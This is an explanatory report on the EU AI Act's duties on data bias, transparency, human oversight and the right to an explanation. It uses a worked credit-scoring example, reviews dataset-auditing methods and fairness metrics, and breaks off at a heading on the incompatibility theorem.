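# Can current techniques meet the EU AI Act's requirements on data bias, explainability and human oversight?

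## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets rules for general-purpose models, and places its heaviest duties on permitted systems it classes as "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people who want a loan. Anyone who builds a high-risk system must examine its data for bias, make its output interpretable to the organisation that will use it, and design it so that people can oversee it. People affected by certain decisions also get a right to an explanation.

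The Act does not require unbiased data or explainable models, although popular summaries say it does. It qualifies its duties with words like "sufficiently", "appropriate" and "effectively", and how much current techniques have to deliver depends a good deal on what those words mean. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), officially the Digital Omnibus on AI and hereafter "the Omnibus", amended the Act and moved most of the high-risk duties to later dates.

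### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Most high-risk systems get that status because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, summarises the list. The uses include remote biometric identification, admission to schools and universities, hiring and promotion, public benefits, life and health insurance pricing, the triage of emergency calls, and several uses in policing, migration and the courts. The list also includes checking the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for fraud detection.

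The other way an AI system can count as high-risk is through EU product law. Annex I lists EU legislation on products such as medical devices. An AI system that is itself such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification only in May 2026.

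Nearly all the duties fall on providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer. Providers based outside the EU are also covered if they sell into the EU.

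Suppose a software company sells a bank a model that scores applications for consumer loans. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. The groups differ in a protected characteristic (a trait on which EU law forbids discrimination, such as sex or ethnic origin). In group A, 80% of applicants would repay, compared with 60% in group B. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

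| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 5,760 | 1,080 |
| Would not repay | 1,600 | 800 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 320 | 160 |
| All approvals | 6,080 (76%) | 1,240 (62%) |

The scorer is equally accurate for good payers in groups A and B, and equally accurate for bad payers in both, yet it approves 76% of one group and 62% of the other. A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

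### Article 10: data

The data duties fall on the provider, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page has the amended text. They cover the data used to train the model, tune it, and test it before it goes on the market. If a system involves no training, the duties apply only to the testing data.

Article 10(2) requires the provider to manage its data using practices "appropriate for the intended purpose". These practices must cover design choices, where the data came from and the original reason for collecting it, how it was labelled and cleaned, whether there is enough of it, and what the provider assumes it measures. For example, a credit file records missed payments, and a provider that treats them as a measure of someone's ability to repay must state that assumption.

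Bias comes next on the list. The provider must carry out an "examination in view of possible biases", though only of certain kinds: those likely to affect health and safety, to harm fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The paragraph singles out cases where a system's outputs shape its future inputs. Credit scoring is a textbook case, since people whom the bank refuses leave no repayment record for the next model to learn from. Having found such biases, the provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. To mitigate is to reduce, so a provider can comply while some bias remains. It must also identify gaps in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and work out how to address them. (A new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive personal data for this work, exceptionally and under strict conditions.)

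Article 10(3) sets requirements for the data themselves. In view of the intended purpose, data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The European Commission's plain-language summary, printed above the article, omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", and describes high-risk systems as using data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force, but anyone who reads only the summary will think the Act sets a standard that no large data set could meet.

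Where applicable, the data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the deployer will use the system. A provider may meet this requirement by combining data sets, so a company whose main loan file contains few group B borrowers can add a second file that contains more. Under Article 10(4), the data must reflect the setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. A scorer trained on borrowers in one country may not meet this requirement in another.

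Article 10 governs the data and how the provider handles them. The Act sets no numerical limit on differences in the resulting decisions, such as the gap between 76% and 62%. Anti-discrimination law may apply to that gap, and Article 10(2) refers the provider to that law.

### Article 13: transparency to the deployer

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". When a bank uses such a system to assess loans, the bank is the deployer, and the article does not mention loan applicants.

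The rest of the article is mostly about the instructions for use, which the provider must supply. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could lead to risks, the oversight measures, and the maintenance it needs. Several of the entries readers would most want are conditional. The provider must describe the system's performance on specific groups only "when appropriate", and its capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". The second entry does not seem to require the provider to build that capacity if the system lacks it.

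If the scorer returns 0.7, the bank's staff could interpret that output by knowing that it means an estimated 70% chance of repayment, and that the estimate is less reliable for people with short credit histories. They could do this without knowing why the applicant got 0.7. Knowing why is much harder, and the article does not explicitly require it. That requirement would have to be inferred from the words "use it appropriately", on the argument that nobody can use a score appropriately without some understanding of the reasons behind it.

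The wording of Article 13 weakens that argument. It ties the type and degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include the deployer's duty to assign overseers, but the applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it owes the bank enough transparency to oversee the scorer, and nothing more to help the bank answer applicants. One could reply that answering applicants is part of using the score appropriately. Both positions seem arguable on the text.

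### Articles 14 and 26: oversight

Responsibility for oversight is split. The provider builds a system that people can oversee, and the deployer finds the people.

The core requirement for providers, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, is that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. The overseer, whom the deployer assigns, must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in a given case, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

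The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provision requires only awareness, though someone who is aware of the tendency can still give in to it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as deployer. The bank must follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. It must make sure its input data are relevant and representative, so far as it controls them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Where EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, following those rules counts as fulfilling the duty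 to monitor the system.

Neither article sets numerical requirements for oversight. The scorer in the example turns down 2,680 people, of whom 760 would have repaid. The Act does not specify how many of those refusals a person must review, how long a review should take, or how many of the 760 an overseer should identify. It does not require human review of every credit decision, although it does require review of every match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. At least two qualified people must separately confirm the match, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

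### Article 86: explanations for the person affected

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a refused applicant their own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

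The explanation concerns the decision and the procedure behind it. A bank would at least be addressing the right questions if it told an applicant that it had relied heavily on an automated score, and that existing debts and a short credit history had counted against them. It would not have to describe the model's internals.

Wendehorst and Dorffner call the Article 86 right to an explanation the only right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people. They trace it to the European Parliament, which added it late; the Commission's original proposal had nothing like it. According to Recital 171 in the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The recital refers to decisions based predominantly on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article as covering any use of a system that could materially influence the result,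 since otherwise it would add nothing to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 86 applies only so far as other EU law does not already provide the right, and the GDPR has an overlapping one.

### Two ways to read the qualifiers

Every duty above depends on a word that has more than one possible meaning. On a narrow reading, a provider or deployer complies by following a suitable procedure and keeping the records. On a purposive reading, compliance depends on whether the measure keeps people from harm, as legislators intended.

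| Wording | Narrow reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficiently representative" data (Art. 10) | The provider compared its data with the target population and recorded the gaps | There are enough data on group B for the scorer to work properly for group B |
| "appropriate measures" against bias (Art. 10) | The provider looked for bias, applied a recognised remedy and documented it | Unlawful discrimination is no longer a likely result |
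| "sufficiently transparent" (Art. 13) | The instructions contain every listed item | Bank staff actually interpret scores correctly |
| "effectively overseen" (Art. 14) | The override works and a trained person has the job | Overseers catch harmful errors often enough to matter |
| "clear and meaningful" explanations (Art. 86) | A readable letter names the system's role and the main factors | The applicant can tell whether there is something to contest |

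The purposive column has decent support. Article 1 of the Act names a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among its purposes. Recital 9 of the Omnibus restates this for bias, treating its detection and correction as a substantial public interest because they protect people from discrimination. Recital 37 describes the high-risk requirements as addressing risks such as bias and a lack of transparency. Perfect paperwork does little to address those risks if the provider's system still discriminates.

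The Act's wording supports the narrow reading, at least in places. Article 10(2) lists practices, and a provider can know whether it has them before it sells anything. Outcomes, however, depend on what a bank does with the scorer years later. A provider facing fines could fairly object if the authorities judged it by results it could neither foresee nor control.

Legislators can state explicitly that a duty does not require a particular result, as they did in 2026 with Article 4. It used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now obliges them to support the development of that literacy, and the Omnibus adds that nobody has to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Articles 13 and 14 got no such disclaimer, which is some evidence, though not strong, that the word "effectively" sets a real requirement.

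The purposive reading looks strongest for Article 14, which states its aim, though even that article requires only that people be able to oversee the system effectively. It looks weakest for the list of practices in Article 10(2).

Wendehorst and Dorffner consider whether a bank could avoid Article 86 by claiming that it had used a high-risk system only in the minor way that Article 6(3) exempts. The wording partly supports the bank, because the Article 86 right applies only to high-risk systems. The right's purpose counts against the bank, because the right would be worth little if a deployer could defeat it by assertion. They conclude that the exemption applies when the system falls outside the high-risk class at the provider's level, and that a deployer cannot claim it afterwards for its own particular use.

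### When the duties start

None of the duties in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26 applies yet, so no court has had a chance to choose between the readings. Under the original Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it the following June. The resulting Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including credit scorers, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union blamed the delay, in recital 40, on late technical standards and guidance and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

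Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A credit scorer first supplied to a bank in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. The recital leaves open whether retraining the scorer on newer loans would be a significant design change, which matters because it becomes less accurate without retraining. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

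As worded, the amended Article 113 does not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026. The amended text, given in full in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets that as the general date and then lists exceptions. The high-risk exception covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no other exception mentions it. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), a conference talk from before the Omnibus, gave the same starting date for Article 86.

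It is doubtful, though, that anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Chapter III, Section 1, are postponed. One could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which can be read without Section 1. Article 111(2) is a stronger objection because it shields "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. Every credit scorer now in use in the EU went into service before 2 December 2027, so on a literal reading the bank using it owes no explanation under the Act until someone significantly changes its design after that date.

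The literal reading relies only on the article and a definition, and a bank's lawyers would start with it. A purposive reader would object that recital 39 is about selling units and obtaining certificates, which concern manufacturers, and that legislators are unlikely to have meant to remove an individual right incidentally. That objection may be right, but until a court or the Commission settles the point, an applicant who wants reasons for a refusal is safer relying on the GDPR.

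## Auditing training data for errors, gaps and bias

The duties in Article 10 take effect for credit-scoring systems in December 2027, and those systems will learn from loans that banks are already making. Providers usually get the loan records second-hand, so they need an audit to find what is wrong with them. Article 10(2) lists what a provider must examine but prescribes no method. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the European standards meant to supply one, which were still drafts at the time. Davenport convenes the working group that writes them. In the June 2025 draft on bias, the heading for measures of bias was marked "help welcomed".

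### Origin, assumptions and relevance

The provider starts an audit by collecting contracts, collection records and the definition of every column, and writes down where the data came from and what it assumes each column measures. In a loan file, the most important definition is that of a bad loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on micro-loans to customers in Spain from a lender that counted a loan as bad after three consecutive months of delinquency. Another lender might count a loan as bad after one month. A provider that merged the two lenders' files without noticing the difference would train its scoring model on two different outcomes under the same name.

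*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into 16 types. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The people who compiled the collection never published definitions of the types, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could call any label wrong.

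Their audit also bears on the requirement in Article 10(3) that data be "relevant". Identification codes from the lawsuits appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier that saw only features of the codes got the document type right 69% of the time, and a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy without them, although the codes had nothing to do with the task. A loan file could contain something similar, such as a branch code that predicts default because one branch lent carelessly. A correlation with repayment is therefore not enough to show that a variable is relevant. An audit can establish that the provider has a stated reason for using each variable, and someone who knows lending can judge that reason.

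### Representativeness and the size of groups

To test representativeness, the provider compares each group's share of the data with its share of the people on whom the deployer will use the system. A group is under-represented if its share of the data is smaller. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) proposes a simple measure, the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. For the credit scorer, this is 80% minus group B's 20%, or 60 percentage points. That figure means little until the provider knows who applies to the bank. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, the data match, but if it makes up 40%, it has half the share it should have.

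The comparison covers only characteristics the provider has on record, and the law restricts collecting some of them. The comparison can also miss a mismatch within a group. If all 2,000 group B borrowers in the file live in one city, the totals still match.

Whether data is "sufficiently representative" also depends on how many people it includes. Suppose the provider wants to know how often the scorer approves people in group B. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the test set has 50 people from group B and the scorer approves 62% of them, the margin is about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 75%. With 2,000 people, the margin is about 2 points.

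Differences between groups are harder to estimate precisely, because both rates are uncertain. In a test set of 200 people from group A and 50 from group B, the 14-point gap between 76% and 62% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the provider could not rule out a true gap of zero.

Combining characteristics quickly shrinks the sample. Suppose group B is an ethnic minority, half its members are women, 15% of those women are over 60, and 10% of those older women have a disability. If the approval rate is 62% in group B and each subgroup, the margins of error are as follows.

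| | Starting from 2,000 people | Starting from 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 2,000 people, ±2 points | 50 people, ±13 points |
| Women in group B | 1,000 people, ±3 points | 25 people, ±19 points |
| Women over 60 in group B | 150 people, ±8 points | About 4 people, no usable estimate |
| Women over 60 with a disability in group B | 15 people, roughly ±25 points | Probably nobody |

To reduce the last group's margin of error to 5 percentage points, the provider would need about 360 of these women. They make up 15 in every 10,000 applicants, so a random sample would have to include about 240,000 people. Sampling the group directly would be cheaper, but the provider would have to know which applicants belong to it.

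An audit can establish how closely the data match the target population on recorded characteristics and how precisely the provider can measure results for each group. Deciding whether that is "sufficient" still requires judgment, because Article 10(3) sets no maximum margin and does not specify how finely a provider must divide the population.

### Finding mislabelled records

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, in this case whether a borrower repaid. Checking every label by hand is rarely practical, so providers use software to pick out suspicious ones. A widely used method is confident learning, from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. Following the description by Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, it would work like this on a loan file:

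1. Split the file into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to estimate the chance of repayment for each loan in the fifth. Repeat until every loan has an estimate from a model that never saw it.
2. For each label, average the model's estimates over the loans that carry it. Suppose loans recorded as repaid have an average repayment probability of 0.8, and loans recorded as defaults have an average default probability of 0.5. These averages become the thresholds.
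3. Give each loan the label whose threshold it exceeds. A recorded default with a repayment probability of 0.85 becomes "repaid". A recorded default with a repayment probability of 0.7 gets no new label, because 0.7 is below 0.8 and its default probability of 0.3 is below 0.5.
4. Count the loans whose new label contradicts the recorded one. Scaled up to the whole file, these counts estimate how many labels are wrong. The contradictory loans themselves go to a person for checking, least plausible first.

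Pickler and colleagues tested this method and many others on credit-fraud data after making 20% of the labels wrong. Each method could flag as many records as there were errors. Standard confident learning missed about 36% of the errors, while the best methods, which average a model's predictions throughout its training, missed about 11%. *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher, 2025) compared 20 methods on tabular data. At error rates of 20–30%, the best found around 80% of the wrong labels, but 35–42% of the records they flagged had correct labels.

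False alarms are common because an unusual record can look like an error. If a borrower with a steady income falls ill and defaults, the record has a correct label to which any model will assign a low probability. Wrong labels also tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, according to Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, and so do correctly labelled cases that are hard to classify. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, people checked the labels that confident learning had flagged in well-known test sets and confirmed 51% as wrong.

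The estimated number of wrong labels can also be inaccurate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that confident learning estimated an error rate of 34.7% on a set of images where human annotators had mislabelled 41.3%.

Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 of their documents and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so a low average can hide a category with many errors. The published results gave no sign of this problem, because the best model scored 98.8% by matching wrong labels as well as correct ones.

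No audit can establish that a large data set is "free of errors", and the Act asks for that only "to the best extent possible". A provider can show that it searched for errors, had people check what it flagged, and estimated the remaining error rate from a random sample. It may have to defend its choice of method, because that choice can mean missing 36% of errors rather than 11%. It could reasonably answer that the best method varies from one data set to another, as both Pickler and colleagues and Ali and colleagues found.

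### Label bias and the applicants nobody lent to

Confident learning flags records that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. It can miss label bias, a systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups, because the error can be part of that pattern. Suppose a bank recorded every late payment by group B but left out many of group A's. A model trained on those records would learn that group B is riskier, and its predictions would agree with the bank's records.

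In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) looked for one-sided errors by calculating which training records push a model towards its mistakes on test data. They changed 20% of the labels for one of two handwritten digits and caught nearly 90% of the changes. On chest X-rays, the altered records stood out less clearly. In both experiments they altered only the training labels, so they could recognise the model's mistakes by comparing its predictions with the unaltered test labels. A lender cannot recognise mistakes this way if its test data come from the same biased records as its training data.

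Testing a model against biased labels can make a growing performance gap between groups appear to shrink. In an experiment on photographs of faces, reported in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers raised the level of label bias from 50% to 75%. The gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the biased labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the clean labels.

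*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two possible explanations for a gap in recorded repayment. Group B may really repay less often, for instance because past discrimination left its members with lower incomes, or the records may understate how reliably they repay. Both can produce the same data, so to tell which is true, the provider needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as how the bank's staff recorded late payments.

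Refused applicants are a harder problem because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose the bank follows the scorer's advice. In group A, it approves 6,080 applicants, of whom 5,760 repay, and refuses 1,920. In group B, it approves 1,240, of whom 1,080 repay, and refuses 760. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true repayment rates are 72% for group A and 54% for group B. If all of them would have, the rates are 96% and 92%. These ranges overlap, so the bank's records don't rule out a higher true repayment rate in group B.

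More data of the same kind would not help. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) proves more generally that different hidden outcomes can produce identical records, even when the records are unlimited. Yet lenders and researchers routinely work with approved loans alone. The main analysis in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, covers 79,251 loans that the lender had approved and paid out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

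A lender has no repayment data on the people it refuses, but it can get some by approving applicants at random. The lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied did this for 1,967 applicants, and 66% of them were bad risks, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the normal way. Selection cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 people the lender refused had defaulted, the overall bad rate among them and the 39,579 it accepted normally would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps in when the lender collected it. Still, the bad rate among accepted customers was clearly a poor guide to applicants in general.

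The cheaper alternative is reject inference, which guesses whether refused applicants would have repaid and adds the guesses to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a new version and concluded that it has only modest potential to improve scoring. They found guessed outcomes more useful for evaluating a scorer. But they based the guesses on scores from a model the lender already used for its decisions, so if that model underrated group B, the evaluation could repeat the error.

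Mansouri suggests that analysts state the assumption openly by setting a limit on how far the odds of repayment may differ between approved and refused people with the same characteristics. If half the approved people with a given profile repaid and the limit is a factor of two, then between one third and two thirds of the refused people with that profile would have repaid. The limit has to come from outside the data. In experiments where known loan outcomes were hidden and about 16% of them then revealed, choosing the outcomes expected to narrow the range most removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% when choosing at random. For a bank, revealing an outcome usually means making a loan it would otherwise refuse.

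An audit can count the missing outcomes in a loan file and put bounds on them, but it cannot make the file "complete". The Act requires completeness "to the best extent possible", and it is debatable whether this obliges a provider to get a bank to lend to some risky applicants. The wording allows that reading, but a bank could object that responsible-lending rules forbid such loans.

### Proxies

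A proxy is a permitted variable, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Deleting the characteristic from the data does not remove that information. To measure it, Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict the characteristic from the permitted variables, and measure that model's performance by its AUC. For the scorer, the AUC would be the probability that, given one random person from each group, the second model ranks the group B member as more likely to belong to group B. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a well-known German credit data set, the other variables predicted whether someone was over 25 with an AUC of 0.79.

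Testing all the variables together matters because several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. The test does not show whether the scorer uses the information, or whether a proxy also has a legitimate use. For example, a bank has good reason to ask about income, even though it may be a proxy for sex.

### Which biases lead to discriminatory models

Ceccon and colleagues compared the three kinds of bias by deliberately adding them to training data and leaving the test data unchanged. They used five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images, and considered one protected characteristic at a time. To create under-representation, they removed members of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they changed favourable labels in that group, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones.

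They then measured the share of truly favourable cases that the model classified correctly in each group, and calculated the gap between groups. This gap is one of several fairness metrics. For the credit scorer it is zero, since the model approves 90% of good payers in both groups. The table gives the average gap in percentage points over ten runs and the strength of the proxies in the original data.

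| Prediction and characteristic | Original data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime rate, ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
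| Credit risk, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Label bias did far more damage than under-representation. Changing all the group's favourable labels widened the gap significantly in six of the eight cases, while removing the group altogether did so in only two. The gaps ended up widest in the four cases with the strongest proxies. This makes sense because the models were not given the protected characteristic and could treat a group differently only by identifying it through other variables. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the strongest proxies one by one, label bias had less effect.

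The weak effect of under-representation contradicts a common belief. It probably arises because a model can learn most of what it needs about group B from group A if income and debts predict repayment in the same way in both. The result may not hold where that relationship differs between groups. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce data on small groups for testing, which is consistent with the sample-size calculation above.

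The results also suggest that leaving a group out can be better than including it with bad labels, but the evidence is weak. With 20% of the labels changed, the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation. All the results also call for caution because the test data were random samples of the original data sets and so contained any label bias already there.

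This suggests that a provider could meet Article 10's most discussed requirement, representative data, and still produce a discriminatory scorer. Article 10 also requires providers to state what the data are supposed to measure, a duty that gets less attention but is more directly relevant to label bias.

### Data bias profiles and the record of gaps

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into a "data bias profile", which a provider can compute without unbiased data for comparison. The measures are the difference in group shares, the proxy AUC and the separation difference, which targets label bias. The separation difference is based on how reliably a model trained on the data ranks people with good recorded outcomes above people with bad ones.

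Suppose the model ranks the good payer above the bad payer in 85% of pairs within group A and 75% within group B, a difference of 10 points. Across groups, it ranks a good payer from A above a bad payer from B 90% of the time, and a good payer from B above a bad payer from A 70% of the time, a difference of 20 points. The separation difference is the average of these two differences, 15 points. A high value means group B's recorded outcomes are harder to predict, as they would be if someone had corrupted them.

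When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly flat on nearly all the data sets. The exception was the reoffending data, where the separation difference hardly responded to label bias. The researchers chose which labels to change without regard to anything else about the person. If a bank's errors instead follow a pattern, such as strict recording in certain postcodes, a model can learn the pattern and rank people well by the biased labels, and the separation difference could stay low.

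Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a proof of concept. It has no thresholds for deciding when bias is excessive, and it handles only two groups at a time. They accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ. A provider can use the profile to compare data sets and decide where to look more closely, but a good profile does not show that the labels are sound.

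The last step is to list the gaps that Article 10(2)(h) covers, with a remedy for each. For the credit scorer, the list might include three gaps. Group B has only 15 older women with disabilities, and a second data set could help with that. The outcomes of the 2,680 refused applicants are unknown, and a limited programme of random approvals could help there. The third gap is the untested assumption that a missed payment means the same thing in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of the outcome, so the provider could check the bank's record of missed payments against a credit bureau's. If the two records disagree more often for group B, the provider needs to find out why before training a model on either.

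## Measuring discrimination in a system's decisions

A provider could fix every fault its audit found in the loan file and still sell a credit scorer that approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B. To judge whether those decisions are unfair to group B, computer scientists have proposed many fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. The credit scorer passes some of them and fails others.

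### The main metrics, worked on the credit scorer

The common group metrics compare proportions between two groups, and a system satisfies a metric if the proportions match. Below, "P(X given Y)" means the share of people with Y who also have X.

| Metric | What must match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | P(approved given group) | 76% | 62% |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | True positive rate, TPR = P(approved given group and would repay) | 90% | 90% |
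| | False positive rate, FPR = P(approved given group and would not repay) | 20% | 20% |
| Equal predictive value (predictive parity) | Positive predictive value, PPV = P(would repay given group and approved) | 94.7% | 87.1% |

Good payers in groups A and B have the same chance of getting a loan, but an approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B. A refusal is a less reliable sign of default in group A, where a third of the people refused would have repaid (640 of 1,920), compared with 16% in group B (120 of 760).

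Calibration is a property of the score, before the bank turns it into a yes or no. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score S well calibrated if, at every value s, P(would repay given S = s) is the same in both groups. Even with a calibrated score, predictive value can differ between groups. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.7, and most approved people score about 0.95 in group A and 0.87 in group B, approved people in group A will repay more often.

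All these metrics compare groups, so a system can satisfy them and still treat two very similar applicants differently. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, rules that out. It requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of applicants x and x′, where f is the score and d measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the decision. Suppose two people with the same income, debts and payment history score 0.70 and 0.55 because they live in different postcodes. If postcode should not matter, d is zero, so their scores should be equal and the system violates the requirement. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that somebody has to supply d from outside, and people rarely agree on it.

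A real bank has no repayment data on the people it refuses, so it could calculate selection rates and predictive values but not error rates. The scorer passes only one group metric in the table, the comparison of error rates, and the bank could not check that result from its own records.

Biased records are also a problem, because a model that reproduced them perfectly would still have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. Selection rates do not depend on recorded outcomes, so bias in those outcomes cannot distort their measurement. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but data from an audit study showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

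### Why equal error rates produce unequal predictive values

The gap between 94.7% and 87.1% follows from the groups' different repayment rates. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. Approved good payers make up p × TPR of the group, and approved bad payers make up (1 − p) × FPR. The share of approved people who repay is therefore:

PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For group A, this is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04) = 94.7%. For group B, it is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 87.1%. The denominators, 0.76 and 0.62, are the approval rates, which differ by 14 points. TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so both gaps come from the difference in p.

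The provider could try to equalise predictive values instead. If group A's results and group B's TPR stayed the same, group B's FPR would have to fall from 20% to 7.5%. The error rates would then be unequal, and group B's approval rate would drop to 57%.

To equalise approval rates at 76%, the bank would have to approve another 280 people from group B. Only 120 of the people it now refuses in that group would repay, so at least 160 of the new borrowers would default.

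### The incompatibility theorem

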